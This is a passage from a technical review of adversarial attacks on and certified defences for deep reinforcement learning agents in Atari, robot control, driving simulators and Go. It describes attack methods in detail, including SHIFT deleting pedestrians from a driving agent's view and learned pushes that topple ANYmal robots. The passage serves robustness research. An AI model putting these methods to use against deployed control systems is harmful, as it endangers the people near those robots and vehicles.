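Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary PGD is weak against agents with memory because it starts a new search on every frame. The perturbations vary between frames, and the agent's memory averages them out, as in the simple model with alternating directions.

Their attack first runs eight-step PGD against the critic on 600 frames, then extracts the 32 image patterns that best account for the resulting perturbations. During the test, it searches for the best mixture of these patterns instead of searching over 12,288 pixel values. It blends each new mixture with the previous one, giving the previous one three quarters of the weight.

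On the walking task, this attack lowered the reward to 704, compared with 832 for PGD over all pixels with the same objective and 935 for MAD. On Pong, a Dreamer agent scored 21 points without an attack, 7 under MAD and 3 under the new attack. Each result is an average over only five episodes.

The experiment gives mixed support to the explanation. Using 32 random patterns left the agent with 887 points, so the choice of patterns matters. But the smoothness that blending added over time only made the attack harder to notice, not more harmful. When Wang and colleagues removed the blending, the perturbations changed almost three times as much between frames and the reward fell to 697, slightly lower than with blending.

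### Filters and attackers who know about them

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also placed filters between the camera and the agent. They tried JPEG compression, random noise, and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They measured each defence by the share of the lost reward it restored.

The first test used an attacker who ignores the filter and computes each perturbation on the unfiltered image. Compression and median filtering restored the most reward, because they remove fine pixel patterns and keep the broad shapes. Noise restored less and sometimes reduced the reward further.

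An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the computation. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker needs the kind of approximation that Athalye and colleagues used. The simplest version runs the real filter d to obtain the agent's output, then treats the filter's derivative as 1 when tracing the gradient back to the image:

∇ₓ L(d(x)) ≈ ∇_z L(z), evaluated at z = d(x)

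Random noise poses a different problem, because a perturbation that works with one draw of the noise may fail with the next. The attacker therefore draws m noise samples nᵢ and averages the gradients:

(1/m) Σ ∇ₓ L(x + nᵢ)

All three filters gave only limited protection against adaptive attacks. Compression and median filtering lost more of their benefit than noise did, but only because noise had helped little to begin with. Filters helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate, whose outline remains visible after blurring, and least when the agent had to balance a thin pole on a cart. Even the adaptive results may overstate the filters' protection, since the gradients are estimates and a better attack could do more damage.

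### Searching for the attack settings

With so many choices of objective, step size and timing, a tester can easily settle on a weak attack. *WMAttack* automates the choice by searching over the attack type, budget, number of gradient steps, restarts and other settings. It starts from settings that worked on tasks where the agent's internal state behaved similarly, and a language model proposes changes after each round of tests.

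*WMAttack* compares this method with two other automatic searches, but not with settings chosen by hand. On 20 control tasks, a Dreamer agent lost an average of 68 per cent of its reward under the settings that *WMAttack* found, 35 per cent under those from random search, and 32 per cent under those from a language-model search that did not use earlier results.

On 26 Atari games, the median losses were 81, 31 and 37 per cent respectively. The means are less informative because of PrivateEye, where the score can become negative and the best attack lowered the score by about seven times the clean reward.

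Some of the advantage on Atari may come from larger perturbations, because the search also chooses the budget. In 14 of the 26 games, the best attack used a budget of 20/255 or more. To measure robustness at a particular budget, a tester would have to fix the budget and search over the other settings.

The search also does not always report the lowest reward it finds, because its score penalises slow and erratic attacks. On a task with a running four-legged robot, it selected an attack that removed 64 per cent of the reward rather than one that removed 93 per cent. On Freeway and a pendulum task, the selected attacks changed about half of the actions, but no attack lowered the reward, probably because the agent earned none even without an attack.

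Starting from earlier results produced a larger final loss than a random start in 85 of 104 combinations of game and attack. Andam and colleagues had found little overlap between the best settings for different defences, but they trained adversaries rather than choosing settings for gradient attacks. The benefit is less certain than that count suggests, because a version of *WMAttack* with neither earlier results nor feedback reached an average drop of 0.615, compared with 0.665 for the full method.

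The best settings used between 4 and 24 gradient steps, so no single number suits every task. On the walking task, a frame-by-frame attack with a budget of 10/255 removed 45 per cent of the agent's reward, while Wang and colleagues' attack removed 26 per cent with more than twice the budget. The two papers tested separately trained agents, but the difference suggests that the frame-by-frame attacks in *CIVA* did little damage because of their settings rather than because memory protected the agent.

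## Lower bounds on reward from certificates

Apart from sampling error, the reward under any actual attack is an upper bound on the worst-case reward. Stronger attacks can lower this bound, but they cannot show how far the worst-case reward is below it.

A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no attacker within the budget can push the reward below a stated value:

certified reward ≤ worst-case reward ≤ lowest attacked reward

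Suppose a policy earns 900 points under the strongest attack anyone has found, and a certificate guarantees 600. The worst-case reward is then between 600 and 900. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof could raise the lower bound. This holds only if both numbers refer to the same policy, attack budget and starting conditions.

### Pushing bounds through a network

Computing a certificate requires limits on the network's output that hold for all permitted observations, whereas an attacker only searches for one harmful observation. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and upper bound on every activation in the network, layer by layer.

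Consider a small network with inputs x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

Q(up) = h₁ + h₂

Q(down) = h₂ − h₁ + 0.1

Without an attack, h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 1.1, so Q(up) is 1.4, Q(down) is 0.9 and the policy moves up. With an attack budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm, x₁ can lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.3, so Q(up) lies between 1.0 and 1.8, and Q(down) between 0.5 and 1.3.

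These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that the policy will still move up. But the overlap assumes that h₂ can be 0.9 in one formula and 1.3 in the other at the same time. Subtracting the formulas first removes h₂:

Q(up) − Q(down) = 2h₁ − 0.1

This difference is at least 0.1, so no permitted perturbation can change the action. Zhang and colleagues certify DQN actions by bounding such a difference for every alternative action.

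An attacker can change this network's action only with a budget above 0.125. Computing separate ranges for the two Q-values proves safety for budgets below 0.0625, so a tester using this method could certify only half the true limit.

Larger networks add another source of error. The function max(0, z) bends at zero, so when the range of z includes zero, convex relaxation replaces the bent line with the whole region between it and a straight line joining its ends. If z can be anything from −0.2 to 0.4, the relaxed output at z = 0 can be as high as 0.13, although the true output is 0. Such errors can accumulate over many layers. Tighter relaxations exist, but Zhang and colleagues note that some can be orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary pass through the network. They used a compromise that is only a few times slower.

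### A perfect score with no certified actions

The action certification rate is the share of time steps at which the proof succeeds:

certification rate = (time steps with a certified action) / (all time steps)

Both versions of SA-DQN had a perfect score on Pong under PGD at ε = 1/255, but the certification rate was 1.000 for the version trained with convex relaxation and 0 for the version trained with PGD. Plain DQN, which lost every point, also had a rate of 0.

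A rate of 0 means that the proof failed at every time step, not that a harmful perturbation was found at each one. It is therefore compatible with both a perfect attacked score and the worst possible one. The PGD-trained policy may be completely safe at this budget, or it may have weaknesses that PGD missed.

Much of the difference comes from the training methods. Convex training lowers the same calculated limit that the proof uses, while PGD training does nothing to keep that limit tight. The certification rate therefore partly measures how well a network suits the proof method.

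### RADIAL-RL and the greedy worst case

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use interval bounds both to train policies and to measure them. Their training method, RADIAL-RL, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For DQN, the penalty for each rival action y is

[Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)] × max(0, highest Q(s, y) − lowest Q(s, a) + η)

where a is the action taken, the difference in square brackets counts as zero if negative, and η is half of that difference. In the two-input example, the difference is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.5 × (1.3 − 1.0 + 0.25) = 0.275. If two actions are almost equally good, the first factor is close to zero, and the network is free to confuse them.

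The measure they propose is Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC). It comes from playing an episode as follows:

1. Calculate the range of each action's Q-value over all permitted perturbations.
2. Find the highest of the lower limits, and rule out every action whose upper limit is below it.
3. Of the actions that remain, take the one with the lowest Q-value at the true observation.
4. Add the reward to the total and continue from the next state.

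Suppose the small network also has a "stay" action with a Q-value of 0.2 and a range from 0 to 0.6. The highest lower limit is 1.0, for "up". This rules out "stay" but not "down", so the procedure takes "down". For policies that output probabilities, the procedure takes the least likely of the remaining actions.

GWC follows one path through the game, so its computation grows linearly with the number of time steps. A complete search has to try every remaining action at every step. Two possible actions at each of 20 time steps give 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest total reward from the complete search the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. It is a true lower bound if the policy and the game are deterministic.

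GWC is an approximation because it chooses actions greedily. Choosing the action with the lowest Q-value at each step may not give the lowest total reward, as with the robot that falls only if it leans twice, so GWC can be too high. It can also be too low, because loose bounds may include an action that no permitted perturbation can cause. GWC is therefore neither a guaranteed lower bound nor a reward that an attacker has achieved.

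Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with the complete search on the first 80 frames of Freeway, recording whether the policy scored a point. The two agreed in every episode at three perturbation sizes. At two other sizes, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the other three. This agreement is encouraging, but errors from greedy choices can't build up much in a task with only one possible point.

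The next table compares GWC with the reward under ten-step PGD, both at ε = 1/255 and averaged over 20 episodes.

| Policy and game | PGD | GWC | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C, Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.755 |
| Plain A3C, BankHeist | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 975 | 852 | 0.718 |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 |
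| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 |

On Pong, plain A3C scored the maximum 21 points under PGD at 3/255, but its GWC was −21, the minimum. Loose bounds are probably why the GWC is so low, but PGD may have missed a harmful attack, and these two scores don't show which explanation is right. RADIAL-A3C also scored 21 under PGD, but its GWC of 21 makes a missed attack much less likely.

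The certification rate cannot be used as a measure of reward. On RoadRunner, 60 per cent of SA-DQN's actions were certified, yet the greedy procedure still reduced its reward to zero. A single changed action can lead to different states, where the earlier certificates no longer apply. RADIAL-DQN's GWC is higher than its PGD reward, but the gap is within the variation between episodes.

Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call RADIAL-RL a "certified defense" because such methods "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". They add that such terms may sound very convincing to a non-expert. Each bound holds only around the observation for which it was calculated, and training with bounds does not guarantee that a proof will succeed on the next observation.

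Robustness can still carry over to levels outside the training set in practice. PPO policies trained on 200 levels of Fruitbot, a game with computer-generated levels, were tested on the full range of levels. Under PGD at 5/255, plain PPO's reward fell from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL-PPO's fell only from 26.1 to 25.8. This is strong evidence that RADIAL-PPO is robust to PGD, but it does not establish a lower bound on reward.

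### From certified actions to a certified total

If a game is deterministic and every action in an episode has a certificate, the total reward is also certified. The attacker cannot change the first action, so the policy reaches the same second state as it would without an attack. The attacker cannot change the action there either, and the same holds for every later step. SA-DQN's certification rate of 1.000 on Pong therefore guarantees a score of 21 points.

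The guarantee covers only the starts that Zhang and colleagues tested, and they note that enumerating every possible start is impractical. However, if 50 randomly sampled starts all have complete certificates, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 5.8 per cent of all starts lack one.

If an action is uncertified, an attack may change it and send the episode down a different path. SA-DQN's certification rate on BankHeist was 0.984, which would leave 16 uncertified actions in an episode of 1,000 time steps. If two actions were possible at each of those 16 steps, the episode could follow 65,536 paths, and each new path may contain further uncertified actions.

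Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, made this search more practical. They first smooth the policy by averaging each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. Smoothing limits how quickly the Q-values can change, which gives each action a certified radius, the largest perturbation that provably leaves it unchanged:

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the two highest smoothed Q-values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is 0.042 in the Euclidean norm.

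The search starts with a budget of zero and raises it to the smallest radius in the episode, where the attacker may be able to change one action. The search then also plays out the alternative action. It repeats this as the budget grows, and the lowest total reward on any path is the certified reward. Pruning and storing repeated results reduce computation. The method requires a deterministic environment, and its guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, not the original one.

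Wu and colleagues applied CROP to policies from nine training methods and compared the certified rewards with the rewards under PGD. For some policies the two were equal over a wide range of budgets, so the worst-case reward was known. Other policies had the same reward as each other under PGD but very different certified rewards. Freeway was much easier to certify than Pong, where the search gave useful bounds only for small budgets.

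### Random noise and whole episodes

A different kind of certificate allows individual actions to change. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy sees it. They give the attacker one Euclidean budget B for the whole episode:

√(‖p₁‖² + ‖p₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where pₜ is the perturbation at time step t. The attacker can spend the budget evenly or save it for a crucial moment. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability at least p without an attack, then under any such attack

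probability of success ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

A policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time is guaranteed to succeed at least 74 per cent of the time when B equals σ, and at least 36 per cent when B is twice σ. The noise works because an attacker who shifts an observation by less than the typical size of the noise produces one that the policy might have received without the attack.

The proof is difficult because the policy's actions reveal something about the earlier noise, and the attacker can use this to choose later perturbations. Kumar and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds, because no such attack can do more harm than one that uses the entire budget on a single number at the first time step. They also constructed a one-step game in which an attacker achieves exactly the stated bound, so nobody can improve the bound without using more information about the task.

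When rewards take more than two values, the formula applies to each reward level separately. Suppose a policy earns at least 10 points in 95 per cent of episodes and at least 20 in half of them, so its average is at least 14.5. With B equal to σ, these probabilities are still at least 74 and 16 per cent, which guarantees an average of about 9.0.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the unattacked probabilities from 10,000 episodes and gave the bounds at 95 per cent confidence. On CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified lower bound on the smoothed policy's reward was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under attack. This comparison is strong because the smoothed policy's worst-case reward is at least its lower bound, and the undefended policy's worst-case reward is at most what it earned under attack.

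Their attack on the smoothed policies reduced reward much less than the certificate allows. They could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

The certificates did not scale to full games of Pong, likely because the formula treats the whole game as a single event. It allows for the possibility that one perturbation in the first rally ruins every later rally, even though play restarts after each point.

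The problem is worse if the attacker has a separate budget ε at every time step, as in most of the tests in earlier sections. Over H time steps, the combined perturbation can have length ε√H. Wu and colleagues use this to bound the median reward under attack by a lower percentile of the reward without one:

percentile = Φ( −ε√H/σ )

If ε is a tenth of σ, the bound for an episode of 100 time steps is the 16th percentile. For 1,000 time steps it is the 0.08th percentile, or roughly the worst episode in 1,300.

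### Risk-sensitive bounds in 2026

The bounds above concern average or median rewards, or the probability of success. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended smoothing to a measure that gives extra weight to bad episodes:

U = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)], with β below zero

R is the total reward, and E is the average over episodes. If a policy's total reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average is 0.5, but its score with β = −1 is 0.38. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the average.

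The certificate relies on a limit on how much an attack can change the distribution of episodes. For a budget in the ℓ1 norm, the total variation distance between attacked and unattacked episodes is at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

The method then finds the lowest score that any distribution within this distance could have, including distributions that no real attack can produce. Including these makes the problem convex and reduces it to a search over two numbers.

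The bounds hold at 99 per cent confidence. They require the policy to receive Gaussian noise and assume that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. The theory does not cover the maximum norm. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues supports the initial-state assumption for Euclidean budgets. It also supports it for ℓ1 budgets, because a perturbation's Euclidean length is never greater than its ℓ1 length. For norms with p above 2, it remains an assumption.

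Li and colleagues tested Lunar Lander with noise of 0.05, CartPole with 0.2 and a machine-replacement problem with 0.5. For Lunar Lander, where they considered budgets between 0 and 1, the formula gives a distance limit of 0.38 at a budget of 0.05, 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.95 at 0.2. Since the distance cannot exceed 1, the ℓ1 certificate excludes very little over most of the tested range.

Training policies to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially at larger budgets. On Lunar Lander, the bounds on average reward rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The bounds rose and fell similarly on the other two tasks.

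The machine problem suggests why, since maintenance costs 2 but waiting until the machine reaches its worst condition costs 5. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading is less likely to make it wait too long, but a policy that is too cautious spends money on unnecessary repairs. Li and colleagues report no rewards under attack, so the gap between their bounds and an upper bound is unknown.

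### Budgets, norms and simulators

Certificates for image-based policies cover small perturbations. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by one brightness level, the usual Atari budget, gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 84/255, or 0.33. Over 1,000 time steps, the combined length is 10.4. Setting σ equal to B in the smoothing formula would then require noise with a standard deviation of 10.4 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would make the image unrecognizable. Wu and colleagues found that noise between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the policies on Pong.

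Moving a certificate from one norm to another usually weakens it. A certified Euclidean radius of 0.042 on such an image guarantees safety in the maximum norm only up to 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness level. A certificate in any of these norms also offers little assurance for shifted or darkened images, because these transformations may change many pixels by more than the budget. Oikarinen and colleagues list both this and changes to the environment as limitations of their own work.

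Proving a tighter lower bound takes more computation. Finding the exact set of actions that an attacker can cause is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Faster methods calculate a larger set, so their lower bound may be far below the true worst case. Smoothing avoids analysing the network, but it requires thousands of episodes and a policy that still works with noisy observations.

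For continuous actions, a certificate for each time step can only limit how much the action changes. Zhang and colleagues explain that turning this into a limit on lost reward requires knowing how the environment responds to every slightly different action, which is difficult for all but the simplest tasks. Smoothing doesn't require this knowledge. Kumar and colleagues used it on a task with continuous actions, driving a car up a hill.

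The success probability in the smoothing formula comes from episodes in one simulator. If a real robot has more friction or a slower motor than the simulated one, its success rate without an attack may be lower, and the certificate calculated in the simulator no longer applies.

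## Altered images, pushed robots and a Go program: tests outside the budget

The attacks and certificates described so far cover only false observations in the permitted set B(s). A policy in use can also face disturbances outside that set, such as a tilted camera, a push to a robot or an unfamiliar move by an opponent. Researchers have used such disturbances to defeat policies for Atari games, four-legged robots and the board game Go, and some of those policies were very strong by ordinary measures.

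### Tilting and brightening the screen

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied six ordinary image changes to Atari policies trained with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN:

- brightness and contrast, which multiplies every pixel by α and adds β;
- blur, from a median filter over 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 blocks;
- rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees;
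- a shift of one or two pixels along one or both axes;
- a change of perspective that moves no corner by more than three pixels;
- compression artefacts like those in a JPEG file.

For each game, Korkmaz chose one size for each change and applied it to every frame. This method requires no gradients or knowledge of the policy's weights.

A person would hardly notice many of these changes, but they are far outside the usual Atari budget of one brightness level. Shifting a white ball by one pixel on a black background changes the pixels along its edge by 255 levels. On BankHeist, Korkmaz used α = 1.2 and β = 40, which raises a pixel from level 100 to level 160. Some settings were much more noticeable, such as α = 2.4 and β = −275 on Riverraid, which turn every pixel below about level 115 black.

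Korkmaz measured the damage as

impact = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − minimum score)

An impact of 1 means that the policy's score fell to the fixed minimum for the game. Under the six changes, the ordinary policy scored between −21 and −19.4 points on Pong. On BankHeist, it scored between 1 and 18 points, an impact of at least 0.96.

Korkmaz also ran a gradient attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the action. On JamesBond its impact was 0.45, while the image changes had impacts of 0.64 to 0.91. This doesn't show that image changes are stronger than gradient attacks in general, because this attack minimised perturbation size rather than reward.

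Two of the policies were trained to resist small perturbations, one with SA-DDQN, the Double DQN version of SA-DQN, and the other with RADIAL. For these two policies and the ordinary one, the impact on BankHeist and Pong was at least 0.88 in 34 of the 36 combinations of policy, game and image change. Both exceptions were SA-DDQN with blur, where the impact was 0.81 on Pong and only 0.003 on BankHeist. Blur had an impact of 0.98 on the ordinary policy in BankHeist.

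When every policy collapses, the test cannot rank them, so Korkmaz also varied the size of the changes. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 levels removed nearly all of an adversarially trained policy's reward but barely affected the ordinarily trained one. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies. The blur result on BankHeist is a clear exception, so the conclusion holds for only some image changes.

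The brightness result is consistent with the earlier tests. An increase of 3.1 levels is three times the training budget, and the PGD version of SA-DQN had already collapsed on Pong under PGD at 3/255. Surprisingly, the ordinary policy withstood the same brightening. Apparently, training against small perturbations can make a policy more fragile to larger, simpler ones.

Korkmaz's explanation is that gradient attacks add fine patterns to an image, while brightness and contrast changes alter broad areas, so training a policy against gradient attacks makes it more vulnerable to these broad changes. This can only be part of the answer, because B(s) also contains the image with every pixel brightened by one level, so the training covered a small version of the brightness change.

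### Removing a pedestrian from the image

Tilting a Pong screen doesn't change the ball's position relative to the paddles. Sun and colleagues, who tested the diffusion-based defence DP-DQN on Freeway, also designed an attack called SHIFT that changes what an image depicts. In their driving example, it deletes the pedestrians from a crosswalk.

SHIFT relies on a diffusion model that has learned from unattacked play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. At each attacked time step, it works as follows:

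1. Start with random noise and let the diffusion model remove a little of it.
2. Compute the gradient of log Q(s, π(ŝ)), where s is the true state and ŝ is the unfinished image, and move the image in the direction that lowers this value.
3. Adjust the image so that a second network, trained to reproduce genuine frames, can reproduce it well.
4. Repeat until the image is free of noise, then show it to the policy.

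This is still a multi-step gradient attack, with almost the same objective as the corrected critic attack on the walking robots. The diffusion model replaces the projection. It pulls the image towards frames that the game could display, however far they are from the true frame, instead of back into a box around that frame.

SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so most of the scene stays accurate. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the policy has already seen. In the driving example, SHIFT-I can build up a consistent sequence in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

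The table gives DP-DQN's average reward on Freeway over ten runs, along with the share of actions that each attack changed.

| Attack | Reward | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 27% |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 23% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51% |

SHIFT-O changed fewer of the policy's actions than the rotation did, but it reduced reward more because its gradient steers the policy toward harmful actions. Under SHIFT-I, the policy earned about half as much as the Freeway policy that seemed to ignore the screen, so it would probably have done better with a blank screen.

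CAR-DQN kept all 21 points on Pong at 5/255 under both PGD and MinBest but averaged −20.8 under SHIFT-O. In the driving simulator AirSim, plain DQN scored 40.3 without an attack and 9.8 under SHIFT-O. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN scored 5.4, 5.2 and 0.9 under the same attack. As in Korkmaz's brightness test, training for small perturbations did not protect against a different kind of change.

Such scores are harder to interpret than scores under a small budget. If the attacker deletes a pedestrian and nothing else in the image reveals one, no policy that acts on that image alone could know to brake. SHIFT-O can make a pedestrian vanish between two frames, which a policy with memory might notice. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but a single genuine frame would reveal the attack. Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between changing the meaning of a frame, agreeing with earlier frames and staying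 close to the truth, and argue that existing attacks achieve only two of the three.

Venkatesh and colleagues exclude diffusion attacks from their threat model. Their defence keeps a list of the possible true states within ε of what the policy has observed, then chooses the action with the best worst case over that list. If a false frame can be any distance from the true one, the list may not contain the true state, and the guarantee no longer holds.

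### Pushing a four-legged robot

A push changes the robot's real motion as well as its observations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used pushes, false readings and badly timed commands to attack policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms. Like the learned adversaries for Ant and HalfCheetah, their attacker is a network trained by reinforcement learning, but it is trained to make the robot fail rather than to minimise the robot's reward.

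Shi and colleagues also trained an attacker on the policy's reward with the sign reversed, but it could not make the robot fall. A fallen robot stops incurring penalties for poor speed and strained joints, so this attacker gained more by keeping the robot upright and walking badly. Their successful attacker loses a point for every time step the robot survives and earns bonuses for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints. The attack that removes the most reward is therefore not always the most dangerous, and the fraction of reward retained can be a poor measure of safety.

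#### Attack, retraining and renewed attack

They first tested a simple policy for walking without seeing the terrain. The robot had to move forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the attacker pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis.

1. In the first stage, the attacker could push sideways in only one direction. It learned to make the robot fall.
2. Shi and colleagues then trained the policy further under these attacks.
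3. They trained a new attacker that could push in both directions. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side that the first attacker had not been allowed to use.

The second success is unsurprising, because the new attacker had options that the retraining had not covered. In a second, more informative experiment, the policy had initially trained only with pushes roughly along its direction of travel, and both attackers could push from either side. The first attacker pushed the robot to the left. After retraining, the next one pushed it to the right. A second round of retraining made the policy more resistant to pushes from both sides.

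#### Random pushes and human attackers

Shi and colleagues compared the learned attacker with four standard tests: a constant random push, a new random push every two seconds, a push of maximum force in a new random direction every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time.

Both results can be correct. No failures in 1,000 trials means, with 95 per cent confidence, that such random pushes cause a fall less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. This helps estimate the risk from accidental bumps, but is almost no help in estimating the risk from a sequence of pushes timed to the robot's steps.

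A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood larger pushes than one trained without them, but a learned attacker could still make the robot fall.

People also had difficulty finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick. Three succeeded, taking an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to make it fall. A learned attacker limited to five changes per second, and without access to the joint readings, took 1.38 seconds.

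#### Three degrees of error on the real robot

The second policy was much stronger. It can perceive the terrain, has a memory, and had controlled robots for the winning team in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The attacker could use three channels:

- speed commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second;
- errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation;
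- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet.

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second time step, so going from no error to the full 3 degrees took at least 0.2 seconds. Liang and colleagues placed a very similar limit on linked perturbations. Toppling the robot required perturbing at least two channels, and any two were enough.

On the physical robot, Shi and colleagues reproduced the attack that combined commands with orientation errors. It destabilised the robot with errors of up to 3 degrees and failed when they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, just as in simulation. They stopped the hardware trials just before the robot hit the ground. For learned attacks that used forces, they ran only simulations, because they could not reproduce those forces accurately on the hardware.

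They then retrained the policy, with a 5 per cent chance of meeting the learned attacker in place of random disturbances. New attackers could not topple the retrained policy, in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second. This is good evidence that the retraining removed the known weakness, but weaker evidence that no others remain, since a failed attacker may have trained badly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness, and they did not attack the policy's 208 terrain readings.

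The problem can also affect controllers that don't use neural networks. The same method toppled a simulated robot whose controller calculates each movement from a physical model of the robot.

#### A gradient attack on the same robot

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests a simulated ANYmal with the more common kind of attack, which perturbs observations within a budget. The policy receives 34 measurements, and the attacker can change each by up to ε = 0.125.

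Their attack, AGMR, computes one gradient per time step. A network trained by reinforcement learning marks the measurements that matter most, and the attack moves those further:

change to measurement i = ε · wᵢ · sign(gradientᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is β for marked measurements and 1 − β for the rest. The paper computes β by passing a ratio between 0 and 1 through a sigmoid, which keeps β between 0.5 and about 0.73. AGMR therefore never uses the full budget on any measurement, whereas FGSM normally uses it on all of them.

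The next table gives the average reward and the number of falls in ten episodes on flat ground. DI²-FGSM is a variant of FGSM that transforms the input before computing the gradient.

| Attack | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.967 | 0 |
| FGSM | 0.932 | 0 |
| PGD | 0.831 | 3 |
| DI²-FGSM | 0.777 | 4 |
| AGMR | 0.623 | 4 |

PGD did more damage than FGSM here, as expected of a well-run multi-step attack. Reward was lowest under AGMR on flat ground, on hills and among obstacles, but its lead over DI²-FGSM on flat ground is only slightly larger than its standard error, and each attack caused four falls.

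Zhang, Duan and colleagues measured how the policy responds to false inputs, while Shi and colleagues tried to limit their attack to faults that a robot could encounter. For example, they did not alter the joint readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. AGMR can change all twelve joint angles. If those angles are in radians and the budget applies to them directly, a change of 0.125 is about 7 degrees. The AGMR experiment also has no hardware trial, so it is much weaker evidence about a real ANYmal than Shi and colleagues' work.

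### Beating KataGo with legal moves

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move, and with about 64 visits or more, KataGo plays better than any human.

*Adversarial policies* are opponents trained to exploit one particular player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights or gradients. It could influence the game only by making legal moves, not by falsifying the board.

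The attacker learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller enemy group. KataGo then fails to detect that the ring is in danger and loses all of it. The attack won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and it could still win at ten million visits. One author learned to use the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. The attacker is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs.

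An observation attack would probably not have revealed this weakness, because robustness tests perturb the observations that arise in ordinary episodes. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and these rings were evidently too rare in its games for it to learn to judge them. A tester could certify every move in a thousand ordinary games without examining such a position.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions that contain the ring. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual network design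 caused the weakness.

All three defences worked well against the original attacker, and new attackers beat all three.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | No ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
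| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones, after which a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Training the attacker in the fifth and sixth rows took less than 5 per cent, but extra search almost completely defeated it. The defences made KataGo harder to beat but left it vulnerable to attack.

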